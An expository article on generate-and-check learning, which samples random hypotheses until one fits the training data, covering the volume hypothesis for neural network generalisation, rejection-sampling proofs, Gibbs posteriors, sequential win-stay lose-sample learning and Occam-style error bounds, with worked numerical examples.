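# Learning by generate-and-check: stopping at the first hypothesis that fits the data, and what this implies for generalisation

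## Learning by guessing until something fits

Generate-and-check is a method of machine learning in which a program draws candidate rules at random, tests each one on a set of examples, and keeps the first that fits them well enough. When a candidate fails, the program doesn't try to improve it but draws another independently. The method is nearly useless for building working systems, because the number of guesses needed soon exceeds what a computer could carry out. Theorists study it because it is simple enough to analyse exactly, and because they disagree about whether neural networks trained in the ordinary way succeed for a reason that would also apply to random guessing.

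### The algorithm and its terms

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, illustrate the setting with mangoes on a market stall. A shopper scores each mango for colour and softness, both from 0 to 1, and after eating it notes whether it was good. Each mango is a point in a square, and a rule for judging the next one divides the square into a good part and a bad part. Such a rule is a **hypothesis**, which is anything that maps inputs to outputs. It could be a straight line across the square, a computer program, or a neural network with particular weights (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output).

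The **training error** of a hypothesis is the share of the training examples it gets wrong. Its **true error** is the chance that it gets a new example from the same source wrong. A learner can compute only the training error. Researchers estimate the true error afterwards, on examples they held back, and usually report the result as test accuracy. A hypothesis with zero training error is an **interpolator**, and it generalises if its true error is also low. These definitions assume that the examples are independent draws from one fixed source, so they don't cover a shopper who learns to choose mangoes at one market and then moves to another that sells different ones.

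Generate-and-check needs two more ingredients. The **prior** is the probability distribution from which the learner draws its candidates, and the **threshold** is the highest training error at which it accepts one. The algorithm is then:

1. Fix a prior and a threshold before looking at the training data.
2. Draw a hypothesis from the prior, independently of all earlier draws.
3. Measure its training error.
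4. If the error is at or below the threshold, return the hypothesis and stop; otherwise go back to line 2.

Many papers set the error threshold for accepting a guess at zero. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) sets it slightly above zero and applies it to the training loss, which measures how far a guess is from fitting the data. The answers in its task are real numbers, so a random guess will almost never match one exactly.

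Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, describe the same procedure as if the learner wrote down an endless list of random hypotheses before seeing the training set, then went down the list to the first one that fits. The procedure's most useful property is that the training data affect only where the learner stops, not what is on the list.

The hypotheses that pass the check on a given training set form the **accepted set**. Their total prior probability is the **acceptance probability**, p, which is the chance that a single draw passes. The learner needs 1/p draws on average, and it returns a random member of the accepted set, weighted by the prior.

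### Networks that can fit anything

An experiment on image classifiers revived interest in this old procedure. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with 1,649,402 weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, or about 33 weights per picture. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the training loss, using a few examples at a time. With every standard safeguard against overfitting switched off, the network correctly classified all the training pictures and 85.75% of the test pictures.

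Then they replaced the labels with random ones and trained again with the same settings. The network again reached 100% on the training set, but only 9.78% on the test set, which is about chance for ten classes. Training took only a small constant factor longer. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. A short proof in the same paper explains why this was so easy by showing that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n inputs with d features each.

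Classical learning theory gives guarantees by limiting how flexible a class of hypotheses is. If the class is too rigid to fit noise, a good fit to the data is evidence of a real pattern. This argument doesn't apply to a class that can fit random labels, so it doesn't explain the 85.75%. As Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, this doesn't contradict the theory, because the theory doesn't imply that learning must fail without the guarantee.

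A network can memorise random labels, but this does not quite show that it can fit the *correct* labels and still generalise badly. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* by training a network on photographs of house numbers with an added loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a second set of pictures. Training with and without this term gave 100% accuracy on the training set, but test accuracy was 28.2% with it and 97.1% without it. The architecture and initial weights were the same in both cases. In a smaller problem, they found such bad fits close to every point they checked along the path that SGD takes. Ordinary SGD nevertheless hardly ever returns one.

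In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that there is little mystery in how neural networks generalise. A polynomial of order 150 behaves the same way if its loss includes a penalty that grows with the order of each term: it fits a simple curve to simple data, yet still passes through every point of pure noise. Wilson argues that flexibility does no harm as long as the learner favours some fits over others, a case for which error bounds have existed for decades. This seems right but incomplete, because the polynomial's preference comes from a penalty term that someone chose, and it is still unclear where the preference comes from in a network trained without explicit regularisation.

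### Two explanations

One explanation for good generalisation is that SGD favours some fits over others. Zhang and colleagues worked out the clearest case, a linear model with more weights than examples. If the weights start at zero, each step of SGD adds some multiple of a training input to them, so the final weights must be a combination of the training inputs. Infinitely many weight settings fit the labels, but (provided no training input is a combination of the others) exactly one of them has this form. SGD therefore reaches that fit, which is also the one with the smallest norm, that is, the smallest sum of squared weights. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) lists related tendencies that theorists have proved or observed in richer models: towards low norm and low rank, towards wide margins between classes, and towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely alter the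 loss. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) calls this explanation the prevailing view. But Zhang and colleagues had already reported evidence that a small norm cannot be the whole reason for good generalisation. When they preprocessed a set of handwritten digits differently, the norm of the smallest-norm fit rose from about 220 to 390, and the test error fell by half.

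The other answer, the **volume hypothesis**, attributes the preference to the architecture. Alexander and colleagues start with a prior over weight settings, discard every setting that fails to fit the training data, and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The volume of a group of settings is its probability after rescaling. Under the hypothesis, settings that generalise well have far more volume than those that do not. If so, SGD finds good fits because nearly all fits are good, and any other method would find them too unless it was designed to favour bad ones.

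Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, argued for an early version of this. They trained three networks on handwritten digits, once with SGD and once with plain gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step and so has none of SGD's randomness. Test accuracy differed by less than two percentage points, far less than the gap between a normal fit and a deliberately sabotaged one. SGD's randomness therefore doesn't explain why the networks generalise, though both methods still follow gradients. Huang and colleagues tried thirteen optimisers, including two that don't use gradients. The networks trained with each of them generalised far better than a linear model of similar size.

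Huang and colleagues also explained how the volumes could differ so much. A random search lands in a region with probability proportional to its volume, and in many dimensions, slightly wider regions can have vastly more volume. Stretching a region by 1% in each of 10,000 directions multiplies its volume by about 10^43. If good fits sit in even slightly wider regions than bad ones, a random sample will contain almost no bad ones.

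The name covers several claims, and some could be true when others are false. Wu and colleagues measured the set of starting points from which training reaches a good fit. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) measures the low-loss neighbourhood around a single trained network. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) states the hypothesis as a claim about SGD, that it is about as likely to end at a given test loss as random weights that fit the data are to have that loss. Good fits could fill most of the volume while SGD still did better or worse than a typical fit. The version from Alexander and colleagues is the one that generate-and-check tests directly, because the procedure's first success is a random draw from exactly the volume they define.

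Pakman and colleagues think the volume hypothesis itself needs explaining. Whether a weight setting generalises depends on the right answers outside the training set, which neither the architecture nor the training data fixes. If those answers change, the same volume of weight settings can go from generalising well to generalising badly. They would rather start from simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions far more often than complex ones, and derive the volume hypothesis from it for tasks where the true function is simple. This is a fair point, though the hypothesis can still be tested on any particular task. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to relying on simplicity, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. They also know of no theorem showing that the simplicity of an individual hypothesis, rather than of a whole class,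 ensures a low true error.

### Where the idea came from

In 1987, Blumer and colleagues published work on Occam's razor that Buzaglo and colleagues cite as the source of a learning rule similar to generate-and-check. This rule chooses the hypothesis with the most prior mass among all those that fit the data. Both rules need a number of examples that grows with the negative logarithm of the prior mass on the **teacher**, the hypothesis that produced the labels. If the teacher is a thousand times less likely under the prior, generate-and-check needs only a fixed number of extra examples, but it may need a thousand times as many guesses, and so far more computation.

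*Exhaustive Learning* (Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues, 1990) considers the whole ensemble of networks that an architecture can express. It shows that the learning curve (average accuracy against number of examples) depends only on how accuracy is distributed over that ensemble before learning. Suppose, for example, that one candidate in a thousand is right 99% of the time and the rest are right half the time. A candidate with accuracy g passes m independent examples with probability g^m. After ten examples, the candidates that have passed them all are split about evenly between good and bad. After twenty, the good ones outnumber the bad by roughly 860 to one. Cohn and Tesauro saw the appeal of such calculations, because the classical theorems give only an upper bound on the expected error, and in at least one earlier experiment the average error had fallen exponentially with the number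 of examples, much faster than the bound.

Guessing had a poor reputation as a practical method. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio wrote in 2001 that it "cannot be viewed as a reasonable learning algorithm". Random guessing did solve some of the benchmark problems of the time, but they saw this as a weakness of the benchmarks. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) opens by quoting their 2001 statement.

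The name Guess and Check dates from 2023, when Chiang, Ni and colleagues ran the procedure on real networks in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and counted the network as trained if it fit the training data. On very small training sets, they reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Fitting the training set did not guarantee this accuracy. Chiang and colleagues note in their slides for the paper that their network, with over 10,000 weights, could fit the training set perfectly and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Peleg and Hein kept the name when they disputed the finding in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024).

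### A yardstick for real training

Hardly anyone trains networks this way because it takes too many guesses. A hypothesis that labels examples by tossing a coin fits 32 of them with probability 1 in 2^32, or about one in 4.3 billion. With ten classes and 600 examples, the probability of guessing every label is one in 10^600. Random networks don't choose each label independently, and their odds can be far better. They can also be worse. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* notes that many random networks give every input the same label, which is a handicap on small training sets. Either way, the number of guesses needed grows steeply with the number of examples and classes. According to Pakman and colleagues, this is why Peleg and Hein went no further than two classes and 32 training examples.

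The closest thing to an exception starts from weights that gradient descent has already trained. Gan and Isola take a pretrained language model, add random noise to its weights thousands of times, score each altered copy on a small set of problems, and let the best 50 vote on the answers. For models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat the standard methods of further training at equal training compute, although part of the gain came from better formatting of the answers. The method keeps the top scorers, whereas generate-and-check would stop at the first guess that passes. The more important difference is that its prior covers only a small region around the pretrained weights. The share of useful guesses in that region rises with the size of the model, while around untrained weights it is tiny.

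Guessing until something fits is mainly useful as a baseline. Madhow and Wang call a random choice among models that fit the training data perfectly the "dumbest possible" learning rule, and they study it because its success cannot be due to a clever optimiser. If random fits generalise as well as SGD's on the same task, the architecture and the data are enough to explain the success. If they do worse, the gap measures what SGD adds.

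Several kinds of evidence bear on this. General proofs bound the true error of an accepted hypothesis whatever the prior, and proofs about networks work out how much prior mass a given architecture puts on functions worth learning. Direct sampling runs the algorithm itself, but on a few dozen examples at most. For larger training sets, researchers use counting methods from statistical physics to estimate the relevant volumes of weight space without having to sample until a network fits; Pakman and colleagues reached 600 training images with this approach. Others compare the functions that SGD finds with those that random sampling would favour. Program search applies the procedure to programs instead of network weights. A language model proposes programs, a checker runs them, and the prior is good enough that the first success may come after a handful of tries.

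## Which hypothesis the first success is drawn from

The first success is a random member of the accepted set, weighted by the prior. This is an instance of rejection sampling, which statisticians have long known. Alexander and colleagues call the arguments for this result folklore. The proof takes only a few lines and shows which changes to the search preserve the result and which invalidate it.

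### Eleven rules and two examples

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and each hypothesis is a cut-off, c. Rule c labels every number from c upwards "yes" and every number below it "no". There are eleven rules. Rule 1 labels everything "yes", rule 11 labels everything "no", and the prior gives each rule a probability of 1/11. The true rule is rule 5. The learner has two training examples: 3, labelled "no", and 7, labelled "yes".

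A rule gets the first example right if its cut-off is above 3, and the second if its cut-off is no higher than 7. Rules 4, 5, 6 and 7 therefore pass, so the acceptance probability p is 4/11. If a new input is equally likely to be any of the ten numbers, a rule's true error is 0.1 times the distance between its cut-off and 5. The four accepted rules have true errors of 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.1.

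### The proof

To return rule 5 on the third draw, the learner must fail twice and then draw rule 5. The draws are independent, so the probability of this is (7/11) × (7/11) × (1/11). In general, for an accepted hypothesis h with prior probability P(h):

probability of returning h on draw t = (1 − p)^(t−1) × P(h)

The learner could return h on any draw, so the total probability is the sum of this expression over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The series 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)^2 + … adds up to 1/p, which gives

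probability of returning h = P(h) / p

This is the **posterior**, the prior restricted to the accepted set and rescaled to sum to one. In the example, the search returns each accepted rule with probability (1/11) / (4/11) = 1/4. When the hypotheses are networks with real-valued weights, any single weight setting has probability zero, but the same calculation works for groups of settings. The only requirement is that p is above zero, since otherwise the search never ends.

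The first formula also shows how long the search takes. Multiplying and dividing it by p turns it into

(1 − p)^(t−1) × p × [P(h) / p]

The part before the square brackets depends only on t, and the part inside them only on h. So the number of tries has a geometric distribution with mean 1/p and is independent of which hypothesis the learner returns. In the example, the mean is 2.75 tries, and about 1% of searches need more than ten. For a given training set, a hypothesis found on the first draw is no more likely to be good than one found on the hundredth. A quick success does suggest that p is large, which matters for bounds on the true error.

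The same result follows from Bayes' rule if the labels contain no mistakes, because each hypothesis then gives the observed labels a probability of either one or zero. But generate-and-check does less than a full Bayesian calculation, which would keep all four rules and combine their predictions for each new number by vote. That vote is right on nine of the ten numbers and tied on the number 5, so its true error is 0.05 if a coin toss breaks the tie. A single draw from the posterior has twice that error on average.

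### What the search costs on average

The figure of 1/p is the average number of tries for one training set. A good prior doesn't guarantee a short search, even if the true rule is drawn at random from that prior. The eleven rules can label the inputs 3 and 7 in three ways: both "no" (four rules), "no" then "yes" (four rules), or both "yes" (three rules). A labelling with prior mass p occurs with probability p and then takes 1/p tries on average, so it adds p × 1/p = 1 to the overall mean. The mean is therefore three tries, the number of possible labellings.

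The cancellation works for every prior. If a network can produce all the labellings of 32 examples, the overall mean number of tries is 2^32, the same as for tossing coins. This is true even if random weights strongly favour simple functions. The typical search can then be very short, but a few rare labellings take so long that they keep the mean at 2^32. With infinitely many possible conditions, the mean can be infinite. *Species sampling priors through exact augmentation* (2026), a statistics paper, describes a sampler of this type in which every search is certain to end.

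### Other ways to search

Changing how the learner searches can change what it returns, even with the same rules and the same two examples:

| Search | Rules it returns | Mean true error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, no errors allowed | 4, 5, 6 and 7 equally often | 0.10 |
| Ascending list, or a walk up from 1 | always 4 | 0.10 |
| Descending list, or a walk down from 11 | always 7 | 0.20 |
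| Random start, then single steps until a rule passes | 4 (4/11), 5 (1/11), 6 (1/11), 7 (5/11) | 0.14 |
| Best of three independent draws | 4 to 7 in 74% of runs | 0.17 |
| Up to three tries, then one unchecked draw | 4 to 7 in 84% of runs | 0.15 |
| Independent draws, one error in two allowed | all eleven equally often | 0.28 |

A learner that goes through a fixed list returns the first hypothesis that fits, so the order of the list, rather than chance, determines the result. If the list runs from the most to the least probable hypothesis, this is the Occam-style rule that Buzaglo and colleagues compare with generate-and-check. In the table, the ascending list matches the random draw only because the true rule is rule 5. The ascending list always returns rule 4 for these two examples, so its true error would be 0.30 if rule 7 were true and zero if rule 4 were true. The random draw has a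 mean error between 0.10 and 0.15 whichever of the four rules is true.

A walk alters the last candidate instead of drawing a new one. It returns the first accepted hypothesis it reaches, so the result follows a **first-hit distribution**, which depends on the starting point and the allowed steps. In the fourth row of the table, the walk starts from a random draw from the prior, but the distribution of results is still far from the posterior. Every walk that starts outside the accepted set enters it through rule 4 or rule 7, so these two rules have nearly all the probability. The walk returns rule 5 or 6 only if it starts there. SGD also moves in small steps from one weight setting to the next, so the proof doesn't cover it.

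People who revise their ideas step by step have the same limitation. In an experiment reported in *Incremental Hypothesis Revision in Causal Reasoning Across Development*, adults and young children first saw evidence for a simple rule and then evidence against it. Adults did better when they could reach the true rule by amending the first one than when they had to start over, even though the true rule in the second case was comparatively simple.

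A walk can still sample the posterior if it doesn't stop at the first success. Suppose it continues after reaching the accepted set, stepping up or down at random and staying put whenever a step would take it outside the set. In the long run it spends a quarter of its time on each of the four rules. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard family of methods for sampling from difficult distributions, works on this principle. It takes many more steps, and it is often hard to tell when the walk has run long enough.

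Independent draws are sufficient for the proof but not necessary. A learner could cross off each failed rule and never draw it again. The draws would then depend on one another, but the accepted rules would keep the same chances relative to each other on every draw, so the first success would still follow the posterior. In the example, crossing off failures reduces the mean number of tries from 2.75 to 2.4. The result holds as long as the search doesn't favour one accepted hypothesis over another more than the prior does.

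This condition also determines when a learner may look at the data before guessing. In the example, the label on 7 rules out every cut-off above 7. If the learner draws only from rules 1 to 7, all equally likely, its acceptance probability rises from 4/11 to 4/7. It still returns each of the four accepted rules equally often, because the only rules removed were ones that would have failed.

Most practical ways of using the data to generate hypotheses also change which passing hypothesis is likely to come first. In *Grounding Compositional Hypothesis Generation in Specific Instances*, Bramley, Rothe and colleagues studied a game in which players work out a hidden rule about arrangements of coloured cones. Their first model assembled logical statements at random from a grammar and checked them. About 20% of its guesses were true of every arrangement and 15% contradicted themselves. Their second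 model built each guess from the features of an arrangement known to follow the rule, so every guess passed at least one check, and it predicted the judgements of 30 players better. The arrangement it starts from also affects which passing rules it is likely to produce, so its first success is drawn from a different distribution, one no longer determined by the grammar's prior.

### Limited tries

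A real learner has to give up after some number of tries, K. Its successes still follow the posterior exactly, however small K is, because the number of tries is independent of the hypothesis that comes back. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K, or 74% for three tries in the example, and a limit of ln(1/δ)/p tries keeps the chance of failure below δ. Any bias comes from what the learner does when all K tries fail.

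If every proposal fails, the learner can return a raw draw from the prior, as a sampler described in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) does. The output is then a mixture of the posterior and the prior, with the prior's share equal to the chance of failure. The learner can instead switch to a fixed list. *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning* (2026) describes a method designed to return the same hypothesis when it is rerun on fresh data with the same random numbers. It makes a small number of random proposals (five, if the tolerance for disagreement is 10%). If they all fail, it goes through the list and returns the first hypothesis that fits all the data. Every hypothesis it returns has a low training error, but after a failure the choice is Occam-style and no longer random.

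A learner that keeps the best of K draws doesn't need a threshold. If at least one draw has no training errors, and the learner breaks ties at random, the result is a draw from the posterior over interpolators. Otherwise, the learner returns the draw with the lowest training error. When training error takes many different values, the hypotheses that fit better than the best draw hold, on average, about 1/(K + 1) of the prior probability. More draws therefore tend to give a closer fit, whereas a generate-and-check learner with a loose threshold stops at the first hypothesis that passes, so a larger budget can't improve its fit after that.

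A learner can also use random draws to look for the most probable answer rather than a typical one. *Probably Approximately Correct Maximum A Posteriori Inference* (2026) proposes a rule that keeps drawing until the probability of the best candidate so far is within a chosen margin of an upper limit on the highest probability possible. No other rule that uses only random draws can give the same guarantee and stop sooner. Generate-and-check can draw from the same distribution, and its results differ only because it stops for a different reason.

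### Loose thresholds

In the example, a learner that allows one error on the two training points accepts every rule, because no rule gets both wrong. The training data then have no effect, and the learner returns its first draw, which has a mean true error of 0.28.

With more examples, a loose threshold excludes most hypotheses, but those that pass tend to do so only narrowly. For example, if hypotheses label 100 training examples by coin toss and the threshold is 30 errors, about one draw in 25,000 passes. Of those that pass, 59% make exactly 30 errors and 84% make 29 or 30, because there are far more ways to make 30 errors than 25, and far more ways to make 25 than 10. Random networks don't choose each label independently like this, but the same crowding occurs wherever the prior mass rises steeply with the training error. A learner with a threshold of 30% will then probably have a training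 error close to 30%, and reaching 5% requires a threshold near 5% and more tries.

Crowding also makes the outcome sensitive to small changes in the data, since one more error may turn a pass into a failure. This is a problem for a learner that should return the same hypothesis on two similar training sets. The method in *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning* picks a threshold at random from a range and uses it for both training sets, so the threshold seldom falls between a hypothesis's error rates on the two sets.

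### Accepting at random

The **Gibbs posterior** replaces the threshold with a gradual penalty. It gives each hypothesis a weight of P(h) × exp(−β × training error), where β sets how strongly errors count. At β = 0 this is the prior. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil, 2026) shows that the mean training error never rises as β grows. For very large β, the distribution concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest training error, which in the example again gives each of rules 4 to 7 an equal chance.

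With a small change, generate-and-check samples the Gibbs posterior exactly. The learner draws a hypothesis as before, but accepts it with probability exp(−β × loss), which lies between zero and one. In the proof, P(h) becomes P(h) × exp(−β × loss), and p becomes the sum of these products over all hypotheses, usually written Z, so the learner returns h with probability P(h) × exp(−β × loss) / Z. The hard threshold is the special case in which every acceptance probability is either zero or one.

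With β = 4 in the example, a rule that gets one of the two examples wrong has a loss of 1/2 and passes with probability exp(−2), or about 0.14. The learner needs 2.2 tries on average, returns a rule with a training error about 19% of the time, and has a mean true error of 0.15. A Bayesian who believed that each label had a 12% chance of being wrong would do the same. If each of n labels is independently wrong with probability η, Bayes' rule gives the Gibbs posterior with β = n × ln((1 − η)/η). A loose threshold doesn't correspond to any such belief, because it treats a perfect fit and a fit that only just passes as equally good evidence.

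Maurer and colleagues write that sampling directly from the Gibbs posterior is impossible. For large networks this is right in practice, because a method exists but takes too many tries. With the coin-tossing hypotheses, averaging 30 errors in 100 requires a β of about 85, and the search then takes about 4 × 10^14 tries, compared with 25,000 for a hard threshold at 30 errors. The procedure accepts a hypothesis with 30 errors only about once in 100 billion times, because acceptance is certain only for a perfect hypothesis, which practically never appears.

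In general, by an identity in the same paper, the negative logarithm of Z equals the area under the curve of mean training error against β, from zero up to the chosen value. The mean number of tries is 1/Z, so it grows exponentially with that area. Sampling therefore takes fewer tries under a prior for which the mean training error falls quickly as β rises than under one for which it falls slowly.

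The sampler in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* avoids some of this waste. It estimates the average score from a batch of draws and uses that estimate to scale the acceptance probabilities, capping them at one. If the user sets the scale too high, the best candidates all reach the cap and get less weight than they should, and if it is too low, the search wastes tries. For networks, Maurer and colleagues instead use Langevin methods, which follow the gradient with added noise and, given enough time, settle into a distribution close to the Gibbs posterior.

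### Examples that arrive one at a time

So far the learner has had all its data before it started guessing. Now suppose the examples arrive one by one and the learner must always hold some hypothesis. It doesn't have to start a new search after every example.

Buzaglo and colleagues picture an endless list of random hypotheses, fixed in advance. After some examples, the learner is at the first entry that fits them all. When a new example arrives, the learner never has to go back, because every earlier entry has already failed. If the current hypothesis fits the new example, the learner keeps it. Otherwise, it moves down the list to the next entry that fits all the examples so far. The learner therefore always holds the first hypothesis that fits the data it has seen, which is a draw from the current posterior. Starting before all the data arrive takes no additional guesses, because the learner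 ends up at the same place on the list as if it had waited.

Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014), in *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, call this rule win-stay, lose-sample. They state it without the list: keep the hypothesis until an example refutes it, then draw a new one from the updated posterior. Suppose that the acceptance probability was p before the latest example and is p′ after it. A hypothesis h that survives can be in the learner's hands for two reasons. The learner may have held it already, with probability P(h)/p. Or it may have held one that the new example refuted, with probability 1 − p′/p, and then drawn h from the new posterior, with probability P(h)/p′. The two parts add up to

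P(h)/p + (1 − p′/p) × P(h)/p′ = P(h)/p′

which is the new posterior. In the number example, after seeing that 3 is "no", the learner is equally likely to hold any of rules 4 to 11. The label on 7 refutes half of these. The chance of holding rule 5 is then 1/8 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/4, as it should be.

The redraw has to take account of the old examples as well as the new one. In 1962 the psychologist Frank Restle proposed a model of learners who drop a refuted hypothesis and pick another at random, remembering neither what they have seen nor what they have tried. If the learner in the number example did this, drawing each time from the original prior without a check, then 37% of the time it would hold a rule that contradicts one of the two examples. Bonawitz and colleagues note that Restle's model described people poorly in later experiments, since people do remember some of the evidence.

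When the data are noisy, no single example refutes a hypothesis. Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Sequential Algorithm for Approximating Bayesian Inference*, prove that the rule still works if the learner keeps its hypothesis with a probability proportional to how likely that hypothesis made the latest observation. The constant of proportionality must be the same for all hypotheses and must not push any probability above one. The simplest choice is to use the likelihood itself. Dividing it by the highest likelihood that any hypothesis gives keeps redraws to a minimum. Suppose a learner thinks that a block is of a kind that sets off a machine five times in six, and the machine stays silent. If the learner uses the likelihood itself, it keeps this belief with probability 1/6. If the best alternative is a kind of block that leaves the machine silent five times in six, dividing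 by 5/6 raises this probability to 1/5.

In the 2014 study, Bonawitz and colleagues asked preschool children and undergraduates to guess how coloured blocks light each other up, showed them one collision, and asked again. Among those whose first guess fitted what they saw, only 2 of 15 children and 3 of 20 adults changed it. If they had drawn each guess independently from the posterior, 42% of the children and 62% of the adults would have changed. With blocks that worked only some of the time, adults' guesses again fitted win-stay, lose-sample better than independent draws, but children's did so only when a different experimenter asked each question.

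In these tasks people chose among at most sixteen possible rules, and among three in the noisy version. *Algorithms of Adaptation in Inductive Inference* (2022) gave people a much larger space of rules, which they explored partly through experiments they designed themselves. Their second guesses responded to the new evidence but kept idiosyncratic pieces of their first ones. A model that makes small edits to the previous guess predicted this better than win-stay, lose-sample did, so at least in large spaces, people seem to search more by editing their last guess than by drawing a new one from scratch.

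## Guarantees that hold whatever the prior

Passing the check shows only that a hypothesis fits the training examples. How strongly this suggests a low true error depends on how many examples the hypothesis had to pass and how many candidates the learner tried. These two numbers give a guarantee that holds for every prior. If the prior suits the task badly, the search takes longer and the guarantee is weaker, but it still holds.

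### One bad hypothesis, then many

Take one hypothesis, fixed before the training data arrive, whose true error is above ε. It gets each example right with probability below 1 − ε. The N examples are independent, so it passes them all with probability at most

(1 − ε)^N ≤ exp(−εN)

A hypothesis with a true error of 5% passes 100 examples about 0.6% of the time, and 1,000 examples about once in 2 × 10^22 times. But a learner that tries many candidates gives many bad ones a chance to pass. For a fixed list of K candidates, the probability that at least one bad one passes is at most K × exp(−εN). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure that the learner is prepared to accept, and solving for ε gives the **finite-class bound**. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate on the list that makes no training errors has

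true error ≤ [ln K + ln(1/δ)] / N

For a million candidates, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is 1.7%.

As Buzaglo and colleagues point out, the bound applies directly to networks whose weights each take one of Q values, because M such weights can form only Q^M networks. But the resulting guarantee is far too weak to be useful. With 32-bit weights, the network of 1,649,402 weights that Zhang and colleagues trained on 50,000 pictures would need more than 700 million pictures to guarantee an error of at most 5%. This calculation covers every network the architecture can express, whereas a bound for a generate-and-check learner only has to cover the networks it tries.

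### A certificate from the number of tries

The learner doesn't know in advance how many candidates it will try, so it can't divide the risk δ equally among them. It can divide it unequally instead, giving half to the first candidate, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third, and δ/(t(t + 1)) to candidate t. These shares add up to exactly δ, however long the list. If the learner stops at try T with no training errors, then with probability at least 1 − δ

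true error ≤ [ln(1/δ) + ln(T(T + 1))] / N

This is a certificate that the learner can compute from its own search, without knowing anything about the prior. With T = 10^6, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, it guarantees a true error of at most 3.1%. The table gives the same guarantee for other searches:

| Tries | 32 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
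| 1,000 | 53% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| 10^6 | 96% | 3.1% | 0.31% |
| 10^9 | none | 4.4% | 0.44% |
| 10^30 | none | 14% | 1.4% |

The guarantee depends on the number of tries only through its logarithm, so even a very long search weakens it only a little if there are enough examples. In practice, the number of examples is the limiting factor. With two classes and 32 examples, the most that Peleg and Hein used, the guaranteed error is below 50% only if the search ends within about 660 tries. Experiments on that scale have to measure the true error on examples held back from training.

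Buzaglo and colleagues prove a sharper version in which the shares shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/(t × ln²(t + 1)). Its leading term is ln T, compared with roughly 2 ln T in the simple version, and it lowers the 3.1% to 2.3%.

The same argument works if each hypothesis h gets a share P(h) × δ, where P is any distribution fixed in advance. This gives the **Occam bound**, which has ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln K. The 1987 rule of picking the most probable hypothesis that fits minimises this bound. The certificate is also an Occam bound, in which a hypothesis counts as simple if it comes early in the list. Anyone with the same random-number generator could reconstruct the millionth candidate from its position, which takes 20 bits to write down.

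### What the list may depend on

The certificate needs weaker assumptions than the result about the posterior. The draws don't have to be independent or even random, because the bound holds for any list of hypotheses fixed without looking at the training data. In the number example, searching the ascending and descending lists gives different rules, and the certificate covers both. It also covers a learner that keeps searching after its first success and chooses among several hypotheses that fit, as long as T is the position of the one it chooses.

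The guarantee doesn't cover a learner that uses the training data to make up its candidates. Consider a program that stores the 1,000 training labels in a table and guesses at random on every other input. It passes on the first try, so the formula with T = 1 gives a true error of at most 0.37%, but the true error could be 50%. The first step of the proof fails here because a hypothesis built from the training labels is certain to pass, whatever its true error, so the probability (1 − ε)^N doesn't apply to it.

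Milder forms of the same mistake are easier to make. For example, a researcher might run the search with ten architectures on one training set and report only the shortest search. The ten lists were fixed in advance, but the researcher chose among them after seeing the results. Giving each list a tenth of the risk corrects for this and adds ln(10)/N to the certificate, or 0.23 percentage points for 1,000 examples. This correction doesn't work for SGD. The training data determine every step it takes, so counting its steps gives no guarantee.

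### How many examples are enough

A learner gets its certificate only when the search is over. To say in advance how many examples will be enough, Buzaglo and colleagues assume that a teacher labelled all the examples without error. They write p̃ for the prior mass of the teacher, including every hypothesis that is equivalent to it. Their main lemma says that if p̃ is below 1/2, δ is below 1/5, and

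N > [−ln p̃ + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

then the hypothesis that generate-and-check returns has a true error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and the draws together.

The proof relies on the teacher passing every check, so the search can't go past it. The probability that the teacher is missing from the first τ candidates is (1 − p̃)^τ, which falls to δ/2 when τ is about ln(2/δ)/p̃. If the teacher is among them, the returned hypothesis is one of τ candidates that were fixed in advance, and the finite-class bound applies with K = τ and failure probability δ/2. The logarithm of τ is close to −ln p̃, and the factor of 3 in the lemma covers the remaining small terms.

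For example, suppose that p̃ is 2^−100 and that ε and δ are both 0.05. The lemma then requires about 1,608 examples. Drawing the teacher would take about 10^30 guesses, or 40 trillion years at a billion guesses per second, though the search may end sooner because another hypothesis may fit the data first. Halving p̃ doubles the expected wait for the teacher but adds only 14 examples. So generate-and-check is still impractical, but the lemma means that the obstacle is computing power rather than data. The size of p̃ for a real network depends on the architecture and needs a separate proof.

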